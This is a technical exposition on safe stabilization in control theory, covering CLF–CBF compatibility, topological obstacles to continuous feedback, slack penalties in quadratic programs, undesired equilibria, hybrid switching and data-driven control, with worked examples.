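In *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2026) sort the states at which safe stabilization stops being possible into three kinds. At the first kind, the system is about to lose the ability to reach the goal, and at the second, it is about to lose the ability to stay safe. With the limited input above and a safe set from −0.5 to 3, the state 1 is of the first kind and −0.5 is of the second. From states of the third kind, the system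 can reach the goal and can also stay safe, but no single input signal achieves both.

A compatibility check must respect the same limits, because an input that satisfies both inequalities is useless if the motors cannot deliver it. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) gives verifiable conditions that ensure compatibility under bounded inputs on the whole safe set.

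### A hole in the safe set

Even when the inputs have no limits, a bounded obstacle can prevent continuous feedback from being both safe and globally stabilizing. In the planar example, the controller can move the system in any direction at any speed, and from every safe state some path leads around the disc to the goal. But no continuous feedback law brings the system safely to the goal from all of these states.

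To see why, we can draw a loop around the obstacle and let every point on it move with the controlled system. If the feedback is Lipschitz, nearby points stay near each other, so the loop bends and stretches but never tears. If the feedback is also safe, the loop never touches the obstacle. And if every state converges to the goal, the whole loop eventually lies in a small ball around the goal, where it no longer encircles the obstacle. But the number of times a loop winds around a point is a whole number, so it cannot change from one to zero during a continuous motion unless the loop crosses the point. At least one of the assumptions must therefore fail. In three dimensions, a sphere around the obstacle takes the place of the loop.

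The argument does not depend on f or g, so better motors or a better V cannot change its conclusion. It does require the unsafe region to be bounded. No loop in the safe set can enclose a wall that extends to infinity or, in the plane, an obstacle that touches the safe set's outer boundary.

A designer can give up continuity and let the feedback jump between passing on the left and passing on the right, as Sontag's shopping cart requires. The designer can also keep the feedback continuous and accept that the system never reaches the goal from some starting states. In simulations by Mestres and Cortés, their penalty-based controller brought the system to the origin from nine of ten starting states. From the tenth, at (0, 9) directly behind the obstacle, the system came to rest at the obstacle's edge.

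This is also why the definition of safe stabilization matters. Meng and Liu require only that each starting state has some input signal that keeps the system safe and stabilizes it, and the signal can differ from state to state. The planar system meets this definition on its whole safe set, even though no single continuous feedback works for all states.

### Testing compatibility at a single state

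For a given V and h, Mestres and Cortés state an exact test for a conflict. It assumes unlimited inputs, and that some input satisfies each inequality separately. V and h are then incompatible at a state exactly when L_gV and L_gh are parallel and point the same way, so that L_gV = κL_gh for some κ > 0, and in addition

L_fV + cV > κ(L_fh + αh).

If the rows L_gV and L_gh are not parallel, the controller can use one direction of the input for V and another for h. If they point in opposite directions, a large input in one direction lowers V and raises h together. An input that lowers V necessarily lowers h only when the rows point the same way, so that L_gV = κL_gh with κ > 0. The CBF inequality then requires L_gh u ≥ −(L_fh + αh), so the lowest possible V' is L_fV − κ(L_fh + αh). The two conditions conflict when this value exceeds −cV.

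With a single input, L_gV and L_gh are scalars and therefore always parallel, so conflicts can fill whole regions. For example, when the car travels at 20 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s, with acceleration as the input, L_gV = −4 and L_gh = −1.8, so κ = 2.22. The inequality becomes 4 > 2.22(h − 10), which holds for h < 11.8 m, or a gap below 47.8 m. The quadratic program began to require large slack at this same threshold.

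With two inputs, conflicts are rarer. In the planar example, L_gV is the vector from the goal to the state, and L_gh points from the centre of the obstacle to the state. They are parallel only on the line through both centres. For c = α = 1, conflicts occur only on the part of that line behind the obstacle, where x1 = 0 and x2 ≥ 6. A smaller c or larger α shrinks this set but cannot remove it, because h is zero at (0, 6), where safety requires x2' ≥ 0 and stability requires x2' < 0.

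A random start almost never lies on a thin ray, but the loop argument shows that changing V or h would still leave at least one conflict as long as the hole remains.

### Two controllers do not make one

It would be convenient to design for safety and stability separately and let a theorem combine the results. The existence of a CLF and a CBF is not enough for that. Consider

x1' = −x1u, x2' = −x2u.

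This system can move only along the straight line through its current state and the origin, inward for u > 0 and outward for u < 0. The feedback u = 1 brings every state to the origin, and V = ½(x1² + x2²) is a CLF. The feedback u = 0 keeps the system where it is, which makes every safe set invariant and every suitable h a CBF.

Now suppose the safe set is closed and bounded, has the origin in its interior, and has a boundary that near (0, 5) is an arc of the circle with radius 1 and centre (−1, 5), with the safe side inside the circle. The vertical line through (0, 5) is tangent to this circle, so the system leaves the safe set as soon as it moves up or down from (0, 5). It can stay safe only by staying at that point, which prevents it from approaching the goal. The barrier condition does not detect this conflict because h' = 0 at (0, 5) for every input.

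Requiring the safe controller to push strictly inward, with h' > 0, everywhere on the edge does not fix this. It is still not enough if the safe set is also compact (closed and bounded) and a separate controller brings every state in it to the goal when allowed to pass through unsafe states. For example, take x' = u in the plane, with the goal at the origin and a safe set that is the disc of radius 10 around the origin minus an obstacle of radius 2 around (0, 4). One controller can push inward at both edges, and u = −x brings every state to the goal. By the loop argument, no continuous feedback does both.

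Filling the hole does not always help. For example, suppose a boat's motor works only north and south, while currents carry it east or west. The safe water consists of two west-east channels that meet at their eastern end, separated by a sandbank joined to the western shore. The goal is in the southern channel, and the current along the goal's latitude flows toward it from both sides. The current runs east at the western ends of both channels and at the tip of the sandbank, and west at the eastern shore, so the boat can always use its motor to move away from land. But along one north-south line across the northern channel, the current runs west everywhere. A boat in that channel west of the line can stay clear of land forever. If the sandbank did not matter, it could also go straight south and let the current carry it to the goal. But the safe route goes east around the sandbank, and the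 boat cannot cross the line against the current. Its position is an example of the last kind of state that Meng and Liu describe.

One attempt at a proof uses a scaled copy of V well inside the safe set and −h near the edge, shifts them so that they meet, and takes the larger as the new Lyapunov function. The stabilizing controller lowers V and the inward-pushing controller lowers −h. But where the two functions meet, a single input must lower both, and the assumptions don't guarantee that such an input exists.

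### One function for both properties

Quartz and colleagues assume the missing condition. They call V and h strictly compatible if, at every state other than the goal, some input gives V' < 0, and at every state on the edge of the safe set, a single input gives both V' < 0 and h' > 0. They prove that for such a pair there is a continuously differentiable function W, called a control Lyapunov-barrier function (CLBF), that covers both stability and safety. At every state except the goal, some input makes W decrease, and the safe set is exactly the set where W ≤ 1, with W = 1 on its edge.

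The theorem also requires the system to have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u with unlimited inputs, where f and g are continuously differentiable except possibly at the goal. The safe set must be compact with the goal inside. In addition, either the input needed to lower V must shrink to zero as the state approaches the goal, or the system's linear approximation at the goal must be stabilizable by a linear feedback that also lowers the quadratic part of V.

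The converse is almost immediate. Given W, set V = W and h = 1 − W. Any input that lowers W also lowers V and raises h. So if no single function can certify both properties, every choice of V and h must conflict somewhere, at least when the inequalities are strict.

The proof of the harder direction first picks, at each state, an input that satisfies the inequalities there. Because the inequalities are strict, the same input also satisfies them at nearby states. Where several of these regions overlap, the proof then blends their inputs with smooth weights. V' and h' are affine in u, so a weighted average of inputs that satisfy the inequalities also satisfies them. The resulting feedback is smooth away from the goal, keeps the safe set invariant, and makes every trajectory that starts in the set converge to the goal.

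The second step builds W. Let V now be a Lyapunov function for the controlled system. Follow the trajectory through x, backwards in time if x is inside the safe set, until it meets the edge. It does so exactly once, because on the edge it always moves strictly inward. Then define

W(x) = V(x) / V(the point where the trajectory meets the edge).

The denominator is constant along each trajectory, so W decreases whenever V does, and W equals 1 on the boundary. For x' = −x on the set from −2 to 1, trajectories with x > 0 enter at 1 and those with x < 0 enter at −2. With V = x²/2, this gives W = x² for x > 0 and W = x²/4 for x < 0, which together cover the whole safe set.

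The quadratic program without slack requires compatibility at every safe state, which is stronger than requiring it only on the edge. But if the linear feedback in the theorem's second assumption exists, compatibility on the edge implies compatibility at every safe state for some positive c and a large enough α. The blended feedback then lowers V at some positive rate c throughout the compact safe set. It also has h' > 0 near the edge, and further inside h is bounded away from zero, so a large enough α allows whatever decrease in h occurs there. A conflict on the edge does not depend on α, but one inside the safe set may mean only that the designer chose c too large or α too small.

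A weaker converse requires only that some Lipschitz feedback keeps a compact safe set invariant and brings every state in it to the goal, and that h has a nonzero gradient on the set's boundary. The system under this feedback then has a Lyapunov function V, and the feedback satisfies the CBF condition for a suitable increasing function α(h). Since the same feedback satisfies both the Lyapunov and CBF conditions, V and h are compatible, though perhaps not strictly, because a trajectory may slide along the boundary.

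Compactness of the safe set matters here, as shown by the system x1' = x1x2 + 1, x2' = −x2 + u with the unbounded safe set x1 ≥ 0. On the boundary x1 = 0, x1' = 1, so the set is safe under any input. But h = x1 is not a CBF, because at any fixed x1 > 0, h' = x1x2 + 1 goes to −∞ as x2 does, so no lower bound of the form −α(h) can hold. The function e^(x2)x1 describes the same safe set and is a CBF, since its derivative with u = 0 is e^(x2), which is positive.

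### Writing the function down

The definition of W above requires the trajectories of the controlled system, which a designer rarely has in closed form. Liu and Fitzsimmons build a CLBF directly from a strictly compatible pair on a compact safe set. They scale V by a factor s so that it stays below 1 − h in a thin band along the edge. Across the band, a smooth weight b rises from 0 on the inner side to 1 on the edge, and the new function passes from sV to 1 − h:

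W = (1 − b)sV + b(1 − h).

Since 1 − h is at least sV in the band and b grows towards the edge, the change in b also makes W increase towards the edge. An input that lowers V and raises h therefore lowers W. They check strict compatibility with an automated solver. On their benchmarks, which include a power converter, the certified regions were often larger than those from an established method based on polynomials.

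Wang and Krstić (2026), in *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, ask when W can be a function F(V, h) of V and h alone that rises with V and does not rise with h. The derivative of such a function is a positive multiple of V' − κh', where the weight κ sets how much the barrier counts relative to the Lyapunov function. Two obstacles arise. First, all states with the same V and h share one κ, so a weight that suits one state may fail at another. Second, κ has to grow fast enough near the edge, because their version of a CLBF tends to infinity there so that a trajectory along which W falls can never reach the edge.

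Their example is an unstable linear system with three states, V = ½|x|² and h = 1 − x1 − x2. The weight κ = V/(h(1 + V)) works and corresponds to W = Ve^V/h, which goes to infinity as h goes to zero. Replacing h with √h in the weight gives W = Ve^(V − 2√h). At every state except the goal, some input can still make this W decrease, but W stays finite at h = 0, so a trajectory could leave the safe set while W is still decreasing. In general, a weight fails in this way whenever its integral over h down to zero is finite.

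A designer can also skip the single function and construct a smooth feedback from the pair. In *Construction of Universal Safe Stabilizing Formulas with Weighted Centroid Methodology*, Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a weighted average of all the inputs that satisfy both inequalities at a given state. These inputs form a convex set, so their average also satisfies both inequalities. If both inequalities can hold strictly at every safe state, then a smooth feedback that satisfies them exists, and with Gaussian weights the average has an explicit formula. For a single inequality, one choice of weights gives Sontag's formula. The quadratic program's feedback has kinks where a constraint becomes active. In a quadrotor simulation, these kinks repeatedly disturbed the lower-level controller that had to follow the commands, while the smooth formula avoided this problem.

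All these constructions require strict compatibility, or at least a continuously differentiable W. Meng and Liu drop smoothness to cover more systems. They assign each state the lowest total cost of reaching the goal, with a running cost that becomes infinite at the obstacle. This total is finite exactly where safe stabilization is possible, so the function covers the largest region any certificate could cover. The function solves a single partial differential equation, and the feedback derived from it may be discontinuous. Their theorem still assumes compatibility in a band along the edge. They know of neither a proof that this assumption is necessary nor a counterexample.

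### When the model is unknown

So far the designer knew f and g. If several models are possible, the fact that each is stabilizable says little. Take

x' = x + bu, where b is either 1 or −1.

Each model is controllable, but no single linear feedback stabilizes both. The feedback u = −kx gives x' = (1 − bk)x, which converges only if k > 1 when b = 1 and only if k < −1 when b = −1. Nonlinear feedback also fails to stabilize both models. At x = 1, for example, moving the state toward zero requires u < −1 when b = 1 and u > 1 when b = −1.

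A controller with memory can stabilize the system by learning the sign of b. Suppose it starts with u = −2x and switches to u = 2x if the state has grown after 0.25 seconds. If b = 1, the state converges without a switch. If b = −1, the state grows as e^(3t) until the switch and then converges. But if the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the state starts at 0.5, it reaches 1.06 before the switch, which violates the safety constraint.

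Faster measurement helps only up to a point. If the controller reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its input constant between readings, x = 0.95 is too close to the boundary to start safely. Without input, the state would reach 1.05 by the next reading. Staying below 1 requires bu ≤ −0.47, and no single u satisfies this for both signs of b. From a start below 0.905, the controller can apply a small test input and learn the sign of b from the next reading while the system is still safe, provided that the measurements are exact and nothing else disturbs the system. Safe learning therefore requires starting far enough from the boundary to make this test, and the model's worst case determines that distance.

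In *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, Ho and Doyle (2020) stabilize the system x_(t+1) = Ax_t + u_t + w_t without knowing A or the bound on the disturbance w. At each step, the controller writes the current state as a combination of earlier states, using coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values. It then combines the earlier inputs and outcomes with the same coefficients to approximate −Ax_t, the input that would cancel the dynamics. If the state still grows a lot in one step, the controller uses that step as data to prevent similar jumps later. Ho and Doyle prove that only finitely many such jumps can occur and that states and inputs remain bounded.

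However, the bound depends on A and the disturbance, which the designer does not know, so the designer cannot use it to show in advance that the state will stay inside a chosen safe set. The input also enters the system in a known way, so the sign of b poses no difficulty.

### What the data must show

Stabilizing a system requires less information than identifying its model. Data are informative for stabilization if a single feedback stabilizes every model that fits them. For linear systems x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t with exact measurements, this condition is simple to test.

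Collect the measured states as the columns of a matrix X, the inputs applied at those states in U, and the states that followed in X₊. A model (A, B) fits the data if X₊ = AX + BU. One feedback u = Kx stabilizes all the models that fit exactly when some matrix G satisfies

XG = I, with all eigenvalues of X₊G smaller than 1 in absolute value.

The gain is then K = UG. It works because, for every fitting model,

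A + BK = AXG + BUG = X₊G.

The models that fit the data may have different A and B, but they all give the same A + BK. The condition is also necessary, because if two fitting models gave different values of A + BK, one could add multiples of their difference, suitably transformed, to build models that fit the data equally well but give A + BK arbitrarily large eigenvalues. The equation XG = I also requires the measured states to span the state space.

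Suppose the true system is x_(t+1) = 2x_t + u_t, but the designer knows neither number. Three short experiments from x = 1 give:

| Inputs applied | States measured | Best available X₊G | Gain K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 (unstable) | none |
| −1.8 | 1, 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 1, then 0 | 1, 3, 6 | 0 | −2 |

In the experiment without input, b could be any number, including zero, so no gain is certain to work. In the second row, one well-chosen input is enough to find a stabilizing gain, although it does not identify the model. The data also fit x_(t+1) = −1.6x_t − u_t, in which b has the opposite sign, and K = −1.8 gives that model the same closed loop, x_(t+1) = 0.2x_t. The last experiment identifies both numbers, but the state grows from 1 to 6 during it. If the safe set were |x| ≤ 2, the state would have left it by the time the data identified the model.

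Once the data are informative, part of the safety problem is also solved. All models that fit the data have the same closed loop, so they share a Lyapunov function, and any sublevel set of that function inside the safe set is safe for all of them. With noisy measurements, the closed loops differ between models, so the designer needs a single Lyapunov function that decreases for all of them.

### What the relaxed program needs

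Because slack relaxes only the CLF inequality, the quadratic program is feasible at any state where some allowed input satisfies the CBF inequality, even if the system is not stabilizable. For example, no feedback stabilizes the earlier system x1' = x1 + u and x2' = x2, so it has no true CLF. The designer can still use V = x1² + x2² in the program, along with the barrier h = 1 − x1². At every safe state some input satisfies the CBF inequality, so the controller keeps |x1| ≤ 1 for as long as it runs, while the slack δ grows with x2².

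Stabilizability does not guarantee that the program is solvable. For x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the goal is stabilizable. But with the safe set |x| ≤ 2, h = 4 − x² and α = 1, no allowed input satisfies the CBF inequality once x exceeds 1.54. Whatever the penalty on δ, a system that starts at 1.5 reaches 1.54 in less than 0.1 seconds, even at full input (u = −1).

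## Setting the penalty so that the system still converges

Slack keeps the quadratic program solvable when safety and stability conflict. It can also keep the system from reaching its goal when nothing conflicts.

The planar system x' = x + u shows this without any obstacle. Take V = ½|x|² and the soft condition V' ≤ −V + δ. The feedback u = −1.5x satisfies this condition with δ = 0 at every state, so no slack is necessary. The program with penalty pδ² uses some anyway. Its best input points straight at the goal, so we can write it as u = −kx. At distance r from the goal the slack is then (1.5 − k)r², and the program minimizes

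½k²r² + p(1.5 − k)²r⁴.

The minimum is at k = 3pr²/(1 + 2pr²). With this input the state moves as x' = (1 − k)x, so it approaches the goal only where k > 1, which means r > 1/√p. Closer to the goal, the drift is stronger than the input and pushes the state outward. The goal is therefore unstable, and from any starting point other than the goal, the state comes to rest on a circle of radius 1/√p around it. The radius is 1 for p = 1 and 0.1 for p = 100.

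This happens because the two terms of the objective shrink at different rates. For a fixed k, halving r divides the input term by 4 but the slack term by 16. Close enough to the goal, using slack always adds less to the objective than applying the input, and a larger p only shrinks the region where this is true.

The car in the earlier sections does reach its set speed on an empty road, because holding a constant speed adds nothing to its program's objective. But the quadratic penalty makes the last part of the approach very slow. With p = c = 1, the speed error takes about 39 seconds to fall from 0.1 to 0.05 m/s, whereas it would take 1.4 seconds under the CLF condition without slack.

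### Linear penalties

Now replace pδ² with wδ, where w is a positive weight and δ ≥ 0. For k up to 1.5, the cost becomes

½k²r² + w(1.5 − k)r².

Both terms are proportional to r², so the best k is the same at every distance from the goal. It is the smaller of w and 1.5.

| Penalty | Input | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|
| pδ², p = 1 | −3r²x/(1 + 2r²) | On a circle of radius 1 |
| pδ², p = 100 | −300r²x/(1 + 200r²) | On a circle of radius 0.1 |
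| wδ, w = 0.8 | −0.8x | It grows without limit |
| wδ, w = 1.25 | −1.25x | At the goal, with V' = −0.5V |
| wδ, w ≥ 1.5 | −1.5x | At the goal, with V' = −V |

Any weight above 1 makes the state converge, and from 1.5 upwards the slack is exactly zero.

The number 1.5 is the Lagrange multiplier of the CLF condition, which is the rate at which the smallest possible ½|u|² falls when the designer loosens the condition slightly. A linear penalty adds w to the objective for each unit of slack, so when w ≥ 1.5, slack increases the penalty at least as much as it reduces ½|u|². A quadratic penalty pδ² grows at the rate 2pδ, which is zero at δ = 0, so the program increases the slack until 2pδ equals the multiplier. As long as the multiplier is positive, no finite p brings the slack to zero. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic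 Programs*, derive the same equality for general systems, with a penalty of ½pδ² and therefore pδ in place of 2pδ.

How large w must be depends on the system and on V. Where the barrier condition is inactive and the CLF condition requires an input, the multiplier is

(L_fV + cV)/|L_gV|².

For x' = x + bu this equals 1.5/b², so an actuator with a tenth of the strength needs a weight 100 times as large. Doubling V halves the weight. For the car the multiplier is 0.25 at any speed, so any w of at least 0.25 would remove the slack of 0.12 the car used at a gap of 60 m. A designer who wants an exact penalty needs an upper bound on the multiplier over all the states the system may visit. Near states where V and h conflict, the multiplier can grow without limit, in which case no finite weight is exact everywhere.

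### Where the system can come to rest

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that the program with a quadratic penalty can add equilibria other than the goal, and that some of them attract nearby trajectories. Tan and Dimarogonas then characterized all of these undesired equilibria, assuming only that a CLF and a CBF exist.

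At an equilibrium, V' and h' are both zero. The relaxed CLF condition then requires δ ≥ cV, so any equilibrium away from the goal requires positive slack. The CBF condition reduces to αh ≥ 0, which rules out equilibria outside the safe set. Undesired equilibria are therefore either in the interior of the safe set, where h > 0 and the CBF condition does not affect the chosen input, or on its boundary, where h = 0 and the condition is tight.

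Inside the safe set, the system rests where the pull towards the goal exactly balances the drift:

f = 2pcV · g(L_gV)ᵀ.

For x' = x + u and c = 1, this becomes x = 2pVx, so V = 1/(2p), the circle from before. If L_fV is at most v̄|L_gV|² at every state, for some constant v̄ > 0, then all interior resting points satisfy V ≤ v̄/(2pc), and a large p confines them to a small region around the goal. If the drift alone lowers V, as in x' = −x + u, there are no interior resting points for any p.

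Lowering p can move these points farther from the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas simulated the second-order system x1' = x2, x2' = x1 + u with a bounded safe set. In the notation used here, the system stopped 0.86 from the goal with p = 5 and 2.7 away with p = 0.5. With p = 0.05, the point where pull and drift balance would have been outside the safe set, so the system stopped on the edge of the set.

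Tan and Dimarogonas start from a nominal feedback u_nom that already satisfies the CLF condition, such as the one from Sontag's formula. The program then minimizes ½|u − u_nom|² + pδ², which penalizes the input only for departing from u_nom. Near the goal it applies u_nom unchanged, because u_nom needs no slack there and makes the objective zero. They prove that, for any value of p, the goal becomes asymptotically stable and no other resting point remains in the interior of the safe set. In their simulations with u_nom = −2x, the state reached the goal itself, not just a circle around it. Some resting points remain on the edge of the safe set, and the proof does not exclude limit cycles, in which the state circulates forever.

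### Which resting points attract the system

On the boundary of the safe set, the barrier constraint also affects the control input. The driftless system x' = u can come to rest at a boundary point where the gradients of V and h point in the same direction. Whether such a point attracts nearby states depends on the shapes of V and the obstacle.

Reis and colleagues use a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) and the function V = ½(6x1² + x2²). The system can rest directly behind the obstacle, at (0, 4.5). If it is moved a small distance s sideways along the obstacle's edge, the x1 term raises V by 3s², while the edge's curve towards the goal lowers V by 1.5s². V is therefore higher on both sides, so the controller brings the system back to (0, 4.5). Their simulated trajectory from (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, also failed to reach the goal.

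With V = ½|x|², the first contribution is only 0.5s², so V falls on both sides of the resting point and the slightest disturbance makes the system slide around the obstacle. In general, for a system without drift, the resting point attracts if the level curve of V through it bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge. A circle around the goal that passes behind a round obstacle is always larger than the obstacle, so a round V does not produce an attracting point there, though it can behind a flatter obstacle. In *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees*, Matias and Silvestre (2025) simulated a round V with elliptical obstacles, and some of their trajectories ended at an attracting point on the edge.

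### Putting the CLF expression in the cost

Mestres and Cortés add w(V' + cV) to the controller's cost and keep the CBF condition hard. The added term acts like a linear penalty on a slack that may also be negative, so the cost keeps falling when V decreases faster than the CLF condition requires. They write the weight w as 1/ε, so the input is −(1/ε)(L_gV)ᵀ where the barrier is inactive.

Take again their planar example x' = x + u with the obstacle around (0, 4), where h = x1² + (x2 − 4)² − 4 and α = 1. With V = ½|x|², the input away from the obstacle's influence is −x/ε, and the state moves as

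x' = (1 − 1/ε)x.

The system converges only if ε is below 1, and the full decay rate V' ≤ −V requires ε to be at most 2/3. At ε = 1 the input exactly cancels the drift, so every safe state is an equilibrium. Mestres and Cortés remark that ε = 1 introduces no undesired equilibria inside the safe set, but this conflicts with their formula for those equilibria, f = (1/ε)g(L_gV)ᵀ. At ε = 1 the formula reduces to x = x, which holds at every state.

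Their simulation uses ε = 0.01, for which the formula does give convergence, but the inputs are very large. At (1.5, 1), which is 1.8 from the goal, the controller applies an input of size 180. The linear penalty with δ ≥ 0 gives an input of at most 2.7 there. A high gain also requires fast electronics. If a digital controller with ε = 0.01 held each input for more than 0.02 seconds, the state would overshoot the goal by more each time. With ε = 0.5, it could hold each input for up to 1.1 seconds.

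#### The guaranteed region of attraction

The advantage of this design is its guaranteed region of attraction. Mestres and Cortés prove that if a sublevel set V ≤ ν contains no state where V and h conflict, then for small enough ε, every trajectory that starts in the safe part of this set stays there and converges to a neighbourhood of the goal, which the designer can choose as small as desired. Under further conditions, a fixed ε brings the trajectories to the goal itself. The main conditions are that the goal is not on the edge of the safe set and that, near the goal, the drift already stabilizes any direction the input cannot reach.

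To see why a small ε works, split L_gV into a part parallel to L_gh and a part perpendicular to it. When the CBF condition is tight, it fixes the input along L_gh, but the controller can still use the perpendicular direction. This gives

V' + cV = B − (1/ε)|perpendicular part of L_gV|²,

where B does not depend on ε. Shrinking ε makes the right side negative wherever the perpendicular part is not zero. Where it is zero, only B matters, and B is positive exactly when V and h conflict.

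For the obstacle, Mestres and Cortés estimate the region of attraction as the disc of radius 2 around the goal, and note that this estimate is conservative. Tan and Dimarogonas obtain a radius of 3.3 with their own controller.

For this example, a direct calculation gives a much stronger result: for any ε below 1, every trajectory ends either at the goal or at (0, 6), the point on the edge directly behind the obstacle. Where the barrier is inactive, V falls at the rate 2(1/ε − 1)V. Where it is active, the state moves towards the obstacle's centre at speed h/(2d), where d is its distance from that centre, and sideways at (1/ε − 1) times the sideways part of x. Both movements lower V, and they are both zero at the same time only at (0, 6). Trajectories end there only if they start on the line behind the obstacle, where x1 = 0 and x2 ≥ 6, because (0, 6) repels the state sideways. This agrees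 with the simulation, in which only the start at (0, 9) failed. It also means that ε = 0.5 would have brought the same nine trajectories to the goal with far smaller inputs.

A linear penalty on the slack δ ≥ 0 has the same property if its weight w is above 1. Where the program uses slack, its input is the same as with ε = 1/w, and where it uses no slack, V decreases at the required rate.

### Why no penalty removes the point behind the obstacle

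At (0, 6), L_gV and L_gh both point straight up, away from the goal. All the controllers above build their input from these two directions, and the nominal feedback −2x is also vertical there, so none of them can push the state sideways. Raising the penalty only strengthens the downward pull, which the CBF condition still cancels in full.

For x' = x + u and the penalty pδ², the point (0, 6) is an equilibrium for every p of at least 1/36. A smaller p removes this equilibrium only because it makes the input too weak to stop the drift from carrying the state away from the goal, to a circle with a radius greater than 6. For x' = −x + u, Tan and Dimarogonas prove that the equilibrium exists for every p.

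In practice, noise would eventually dislodge the system. With ε = 0.5, a small sideways deviation at the obstacle's edge grows as e^(2t), so a deviation of 0.001 takes about 3.5 seconds to grow to roughly the size of the obstacle. But a designer who wants a guarantee cannot rely on noise, and noise does not free a system from an attracting point like the one behind the obstacle in Reis and colleagues' example.

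### Reshaping V

Tilting V adds a sideways push at (0, 6). For the same obstacle and x' = u, take V = ½(x1² + 0.6x1x2 + x2²). At (0, 6) this function increases towards the upper right, so the controller pushes the state to the left, and a trajectory starting at (0, 9) now passes the obstacle on the left. However, V and h now increase in the same direction at about (0.77, 5.85), and the system can come to rest there instead.

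Choosing a different fixed V can therefore move the resting point but not remove it. In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) prove that at least one equilibrium always remains on the obstacle's edge when V and h are quadratic and the system is x' = g(x)u with g of full rank. They aim instead to make every remaining equilibrium unstable. Their test extends the comparison of curvatures to systems with drift and several separate obstacles. If V fails the test, they compute another quadratic function that passes, and their controller changes V smoothly towards it in the parts of the state space where this is necessary. If no limit cycles exist, the system then reaches the goal from every starting point outside a set of zero volume.

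Reis and colleagues instead rotate V around the goal while the system runs, and they add a barrier condition near the obstacle that prevents V and h from increasing in the same direction. The method requires a convex obstacle, a g of full rank, and a V that is not round, since rotating a round V changes nothing. They prove that no equilibrium remains on the edge, and all the trajectories in their simulations reached the goal. Matias and Silvestre object that the method does not guarantee global convergence and can cause oscillations. The first objection follows from the loop argument, which still applies if the rotation and the input depend continuously on the state. In that case, the system must fail to reach the goal from at least one starting point, even if it never comes to rest.

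### Switching between targets

A hybrid controller combines continuous feedback with a memory that changes in jumps, so it can commit to one side of the obstacle. Matias and Silvestre enclose the obstacle in a polygon, or a polytope in higher dimensions. The region outside this shape is a union of half-spaces, one for each of its sides. At any time the controller works in one half-space and has one target point there.

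In a half-space, which has no hole, the stability and safety conditions are compatible everywhere if V = ½|x − target|², h is the distance from the half-space's edge, and α ≥ c/2. The controller can therefore enforce both without slack.

For the obstacle at (0, 4), take a square of side 5 around it. From the start at (0, 9), the method could work as follows:

| Active half-plane | Target |
|---|---|
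| x2 ≥ 6.5 (above the square) | (3, 6.5) |
| x1 ≥ 2.5 (to its right) | (2.5, 1) |
| x2 ≤ 1.5 (below it) | (0, 0), the goal |

Each intermediate target is on the edge of the active half-plane and 0.5 inside the next one, so the state must enter the next half-plane before it can settle. The controller switches once the state is farther inside the next half-plane than the active one by a set margin. From directly behind the obstacle, going left and going right are equally good, so the designer picks one in advance. Each switch selects a half-plane that faces closer to the direction of the goal's half-plane, so none becomes active twice and the number of switches is finite.

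Matias and Silvestre prove that the goal's region of attraction then includes the whole safe set outside the polygon. The loop argument does not apply here because the feedback is no longer continuous. Somewhere to the upper left of the square, neighbouring starting points are assigned different targets, and their trajectories pass the square on opposite sides.

The method has limitations. The square in this example covers about twice the area of the obstacle, although a polygon with more sides would fit more closely. The basic version needs an input that can push the state in every direction, but an extension covers systems in which the input acts through intermediate states, such as a motor that controls position only through acceleration. When inputs are limited, Matias and Silvestre relax the CLF condition just enough to respect the limit and, like Zeng and colleagues, make the barrier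 rate adjustable. Even then, the program may have no solution on the edge of the active half-space.

### Deadlock between robots

Similar standstills occur when several robots meet. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study robots in narrow corridors that cross. If all the robots brake to a stop before the crossing and nothing makes one go first, they stay there. The paper's quadratic program contains a matrix of yielding preferences that makes the cost asymmetric. For two robots, the extra term lowers the acceleration of one and raises that of the other even before any safety constraint becomes active. The paper gives conditions on this matrix and on the nominal controller under which no deadlock can occur.

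In Rostomyan and colleagues' program, the slack relaxes the barrier condition rather than the stability condition, so that a solution exists at every state despite limits on braking and acceleration. Raising the penalty reduces the slack, but one component remains however high the penalty is, because the robots cannot brake harder than their maximum. Rostomyan and colleagues therefore bound the slack and build the barrier with a larger safety margin than the robots need, so that the robots stay within the original safe set even when the program uses slack.

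## Allowing for a bounded model error

The quadratic program can enforce its two inequalities only on the nominal model. If model error and disturbances change neither h' nor V' by more than d, the true system satisfies

h' ≥ −αh − d and V' ≤ −cV + δ + d.

In the second inequality, the error acts like extra slack, so even with δ = 0 the state may end only in a neighbourhood of the goal, where V is about d/c or less. In the first inequality nothing absorbs the error. Adding d/α to h gives

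(h + d/α)' ≥ −α(h + d/α),

so h + d/α never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. The set h ≥ −d/α is therefore invariant. Safety degrades by a known amount, but the system may enter states that the hard constraint forbids.

Suppose the car has a headway of 1.8 seconds, a set speed of 22 m/s and α = c = 1, and is driving down a 3% slope that the model leaves out. Gravity adds about 0.3 m/s² to the acceleration, which lowers h' by 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 m/s. Behind a leader at constant speed, the car settles 0.54 m closer than the headway rule allows, which equals d/α. On an empty road, under the CLF condition without slack, it settles 0.6 m/s above the set speed on the same slope. A driver would hardly notice the extra speed, but the short gap breaks the headway rule for as long as the slope lasts. Raising α to 2 halves the shortfall in the gap, but the car then brakes later and harder.

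### Restoring the original safe set

The designer can get the original safe set back by tightening the condition by d:

L_f̂h + L_ĝh u ≥ −αh + d.

The error can reduce h' by at most the extra d, so the true system satisfies h' ≥ −αh. With d = 0.54, the car settles at exactly the required gap on the slope. It stays 0.54 m farther back than necessary on a level road and 1.08 m farther back than necessary on an equally steep climb.

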